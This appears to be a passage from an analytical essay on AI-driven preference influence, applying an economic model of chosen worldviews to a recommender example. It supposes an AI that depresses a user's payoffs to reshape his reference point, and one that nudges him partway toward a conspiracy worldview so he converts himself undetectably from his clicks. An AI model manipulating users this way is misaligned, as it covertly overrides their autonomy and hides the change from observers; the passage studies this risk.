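The AI in these simulations learns from its own payoffs and doesn't track the human's reference point, so any effect it has on how the human evaluates outcomes is a side effect. An AI that did track it could keep the human's payoffs low for a while, so that an ordinary payoff later felt like a gain. It is debatable whether that would be preference influence, because the human evaluates the payoff differently but the change may be temporary. Carroll and colleagues express a similar doubt about whether someone who doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten has changed her preferences.

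### Choosing what to value

The economists Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people choose their own evaluations. A person adopts a *worldview*, which determines how she judges her experiences, and she can adopt a different one later. When she considers a future step, she values it partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she expects to hold by then. If $\lambda$ is the weight on her current worldview, a future action $x$ is worth

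$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\text{future worldview}, x) + \lambda\,U(\text{current worldview}, x)$$

Bernheim and colleagues call the willingness to give weight to the future worldview *mindset flexibility*. The two far-sighted Bobs are the extremes, with one judging everything by his present values ($\lambda = 1$) and the other judging each step by how he will feel about it at the time ($\lambda = 0$). In between, Bob values ten steps of strong videos at $800 - 1800\lambda$, so he blocks them if $\lambda$ is above about 0.42. He values the gentler sequence at $640 - 1400\lambda$, and his threshold is again about 0.42. The mild videos determine whether a short-sighted Bob blocks the sequence, but they hardly affect a far-sighted Bob's choice.

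The only players in the theory are the person and her later selves, each of whom may choose a new worldview. In equilibrium, each choice is the best one given how she will choose later. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that if there are two worldviews and each gets the most out of its own favourite action, the person immediately and permanently settles into one of them, and which one depends on where she starts.

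Bob's scores meet this condition. Suppose he can choose both what he watches and which worldview he holds. If he is natural and stays that way, each step is worth 10 to him. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, each later step is worth $100(1-\lambda) - 100\lambda = 100 - 200\lambda$, as he judges it now. He therefore converts himself, without any help from an AI, if $\lambda$ is below 0.45, and stays natural if it is higher. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he never wants to change back.

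In another case, a person is happier under one worldview than the other whatever she does, but a different action is best under each. If she starts with the less happy worldview, she may move towards the happier one in stages, through mixtures of the two. She keeps to her original action until she has fully adopted the new worldview. Anyone who watched only her behaviour would see no change for several periods and then a sudden switch, although her evaluations had been changing all along.

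These results assume that people can adopt any worldview, or any mixture, at no cost. Few people can decide to believe in a conspiracy by Thursday. But the model allows a simple extension in which an AI gives Bob a push. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the conspiracy worldview in his current mixture, and suppose $\lambda$ is above 0.45, so that he would stay natural if left alone. By the same calculation, he chooses to become a full conspiracy theorist once $\alpha$ exceeds

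$$\alpha^* = \frac{200\lambda - 90}{310\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, this is about 0.16. The AI would have to move him only 16 per cent of the way, and he would go the rest of the way himself and stay there after the AI had stopped. At the 16 per cent point, he would still rather not watch the videos, so no one could tell from his clicks that the change was coming.
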